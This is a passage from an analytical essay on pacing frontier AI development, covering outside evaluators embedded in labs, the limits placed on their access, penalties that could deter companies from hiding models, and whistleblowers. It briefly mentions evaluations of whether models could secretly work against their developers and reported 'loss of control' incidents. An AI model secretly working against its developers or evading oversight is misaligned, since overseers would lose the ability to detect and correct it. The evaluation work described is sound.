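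Anthropic's old promise to pause was not a threat either, because Anthropic would have paused alone. The promise would have shown competitors that they could slow down without Anthropic overtaking them, at least until its safeguards were ready. But it also gave them a chance to get ahead at the expense of Anthropic's investors.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises help instead of threatening harm. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, the company commits to stop competing with the project and help it. Such a promise could reduce a competitor's fear of losing, which is part of L. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and it could not help a project that was hiding how close it had come.

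### Evaluators inside the laboratory

The pacing proposals of September 2026 rely on inspection more than threats. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He calls some of the coordination between companies "legally challenging" and says it would need government support.

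Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Its evaluators would get desks, security passes and company computers, and could talk to staff directly, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not cut findings just for being unfavourable.

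These evaluators could find much of what satellites and chip counts would miss. Amodei wants them to examine training as well as finished models, report incidents and check that the company keeps its promises. They could see whether an unreleased model was doing research, and possibly how much.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that later that month six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a White House accord pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and its pledge is much vaguer than a promise to give outsiders the same access as an employee.

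Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofit evaluators, which would use their own money.

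OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall well short of Altman's promise.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to publish what staff tell it |
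| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Initially covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The most important limit here is that Transluce could not tell the public if it found an internal model far better than anything on sale, so competitors would not find out. None of the four groups is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

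Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the research teams' members and can choose which staff the teams speak to. After the July attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators had six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators considered less reliable than human researchers.

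OpenAI has reason to limit evaluators' access, because an evaluator who can see everything could leak the company's most valuable secrets. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe with arms inspectors therefore arises between companies too, though a company can at least sue an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement.

### What would happen to a company that cheated

For now, a company that hid a model from its evaluators would mostly risk embarrassment. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

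In the running example, those penalties can decide whether the gainer builds up. Suppose evaluators would find 70% of hidden build-ups and the gainer still wins 4 if it isn't caught. If publishing the discovery leaves the gainer at −0.5, building up is worth 0.85 on average, so the gainer goes ahead. If a regulator always imposes a penalty that leaves the gainer at −2, building up is worth −0.2 on average, so the gainer holds back. A moderate penalty is enough because detection is good and the response is certain. The threat is also believable because the regulator loses almost nothing by imposing the penalty.

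Current penalties are probably too small to deter large AI companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He worries that companies could meet a reporting rule on paper while ignoring its purpose.

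Amodei's second essay asks Congress for more. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he wants independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor. Anthropic already makes its own new frontier models wait 14 days, except for safety work. A company that secretly ignored a 90-day wait could start using its new model to develop its successor three months before an honest competitor. That is about as long as the leads Amodei describes, so companies would be strongly tempted to cheat, and only someone inside the company could easily check whether it had.

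In December, OpenAI proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before they pass each shared capability threshold, so that they don't lose business by being careful, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. This would give companies a reason to hold back, which neither OpenAI's exception nor Anthropic's revised policy does. Someone would still have to decide who has crossed a threshold and stop those who cross too early.

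### Courts, staff and investors

A state that suspects another of cheating has no court to turn to, but a company can complain to a regulator that can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. An investigation also protects honest companies from false alarms, because they can respond before anyone punishes them. The FTC has opened an investigation of the leading AI companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as about 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But investigations take months or years, and a company might benefit from a hidden lead before one finishes.

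Competitors may hear about a build-up from the people working on it. Californian courts generally won't enforce a contract that stops an engineer from joining a competitor, and many AI researchers have friends at several laboratories. If gossip and new recruits gave a competitor a 30% chance of discovering a build-up each month, its chance of discovering one within three months would be about 66%. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. People that concerned about the danger might report a secret project.

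Employees who tell a competitor about an unreleased model might also lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed this. One of the fired employees said former colleagues were now afraid to talk. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but an employee who tells a competitor about an unreleased model may be revealing a trade secret.

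Investors push companies towards both speed and openness. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic was delaying its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial". Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock-market listing. A company that holds back can therefore expect its investors to notice the lost sales. But secrecy also loses sales, because a model that nobody outside the company can use earns money only if it speeds up research or improves a later product. A company that needs to raise billions of dollars also has a reason to boast about its best work.

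Chinese companies are mostly beyond the reach of American regulators and courts. Anthropic already refuses to sell to companies based in China, as Mowshowitz notes, so it has little access left to cut off. If it suspected a Chinese lab of hiding a dangerous model, it would have to ask the US government to act.
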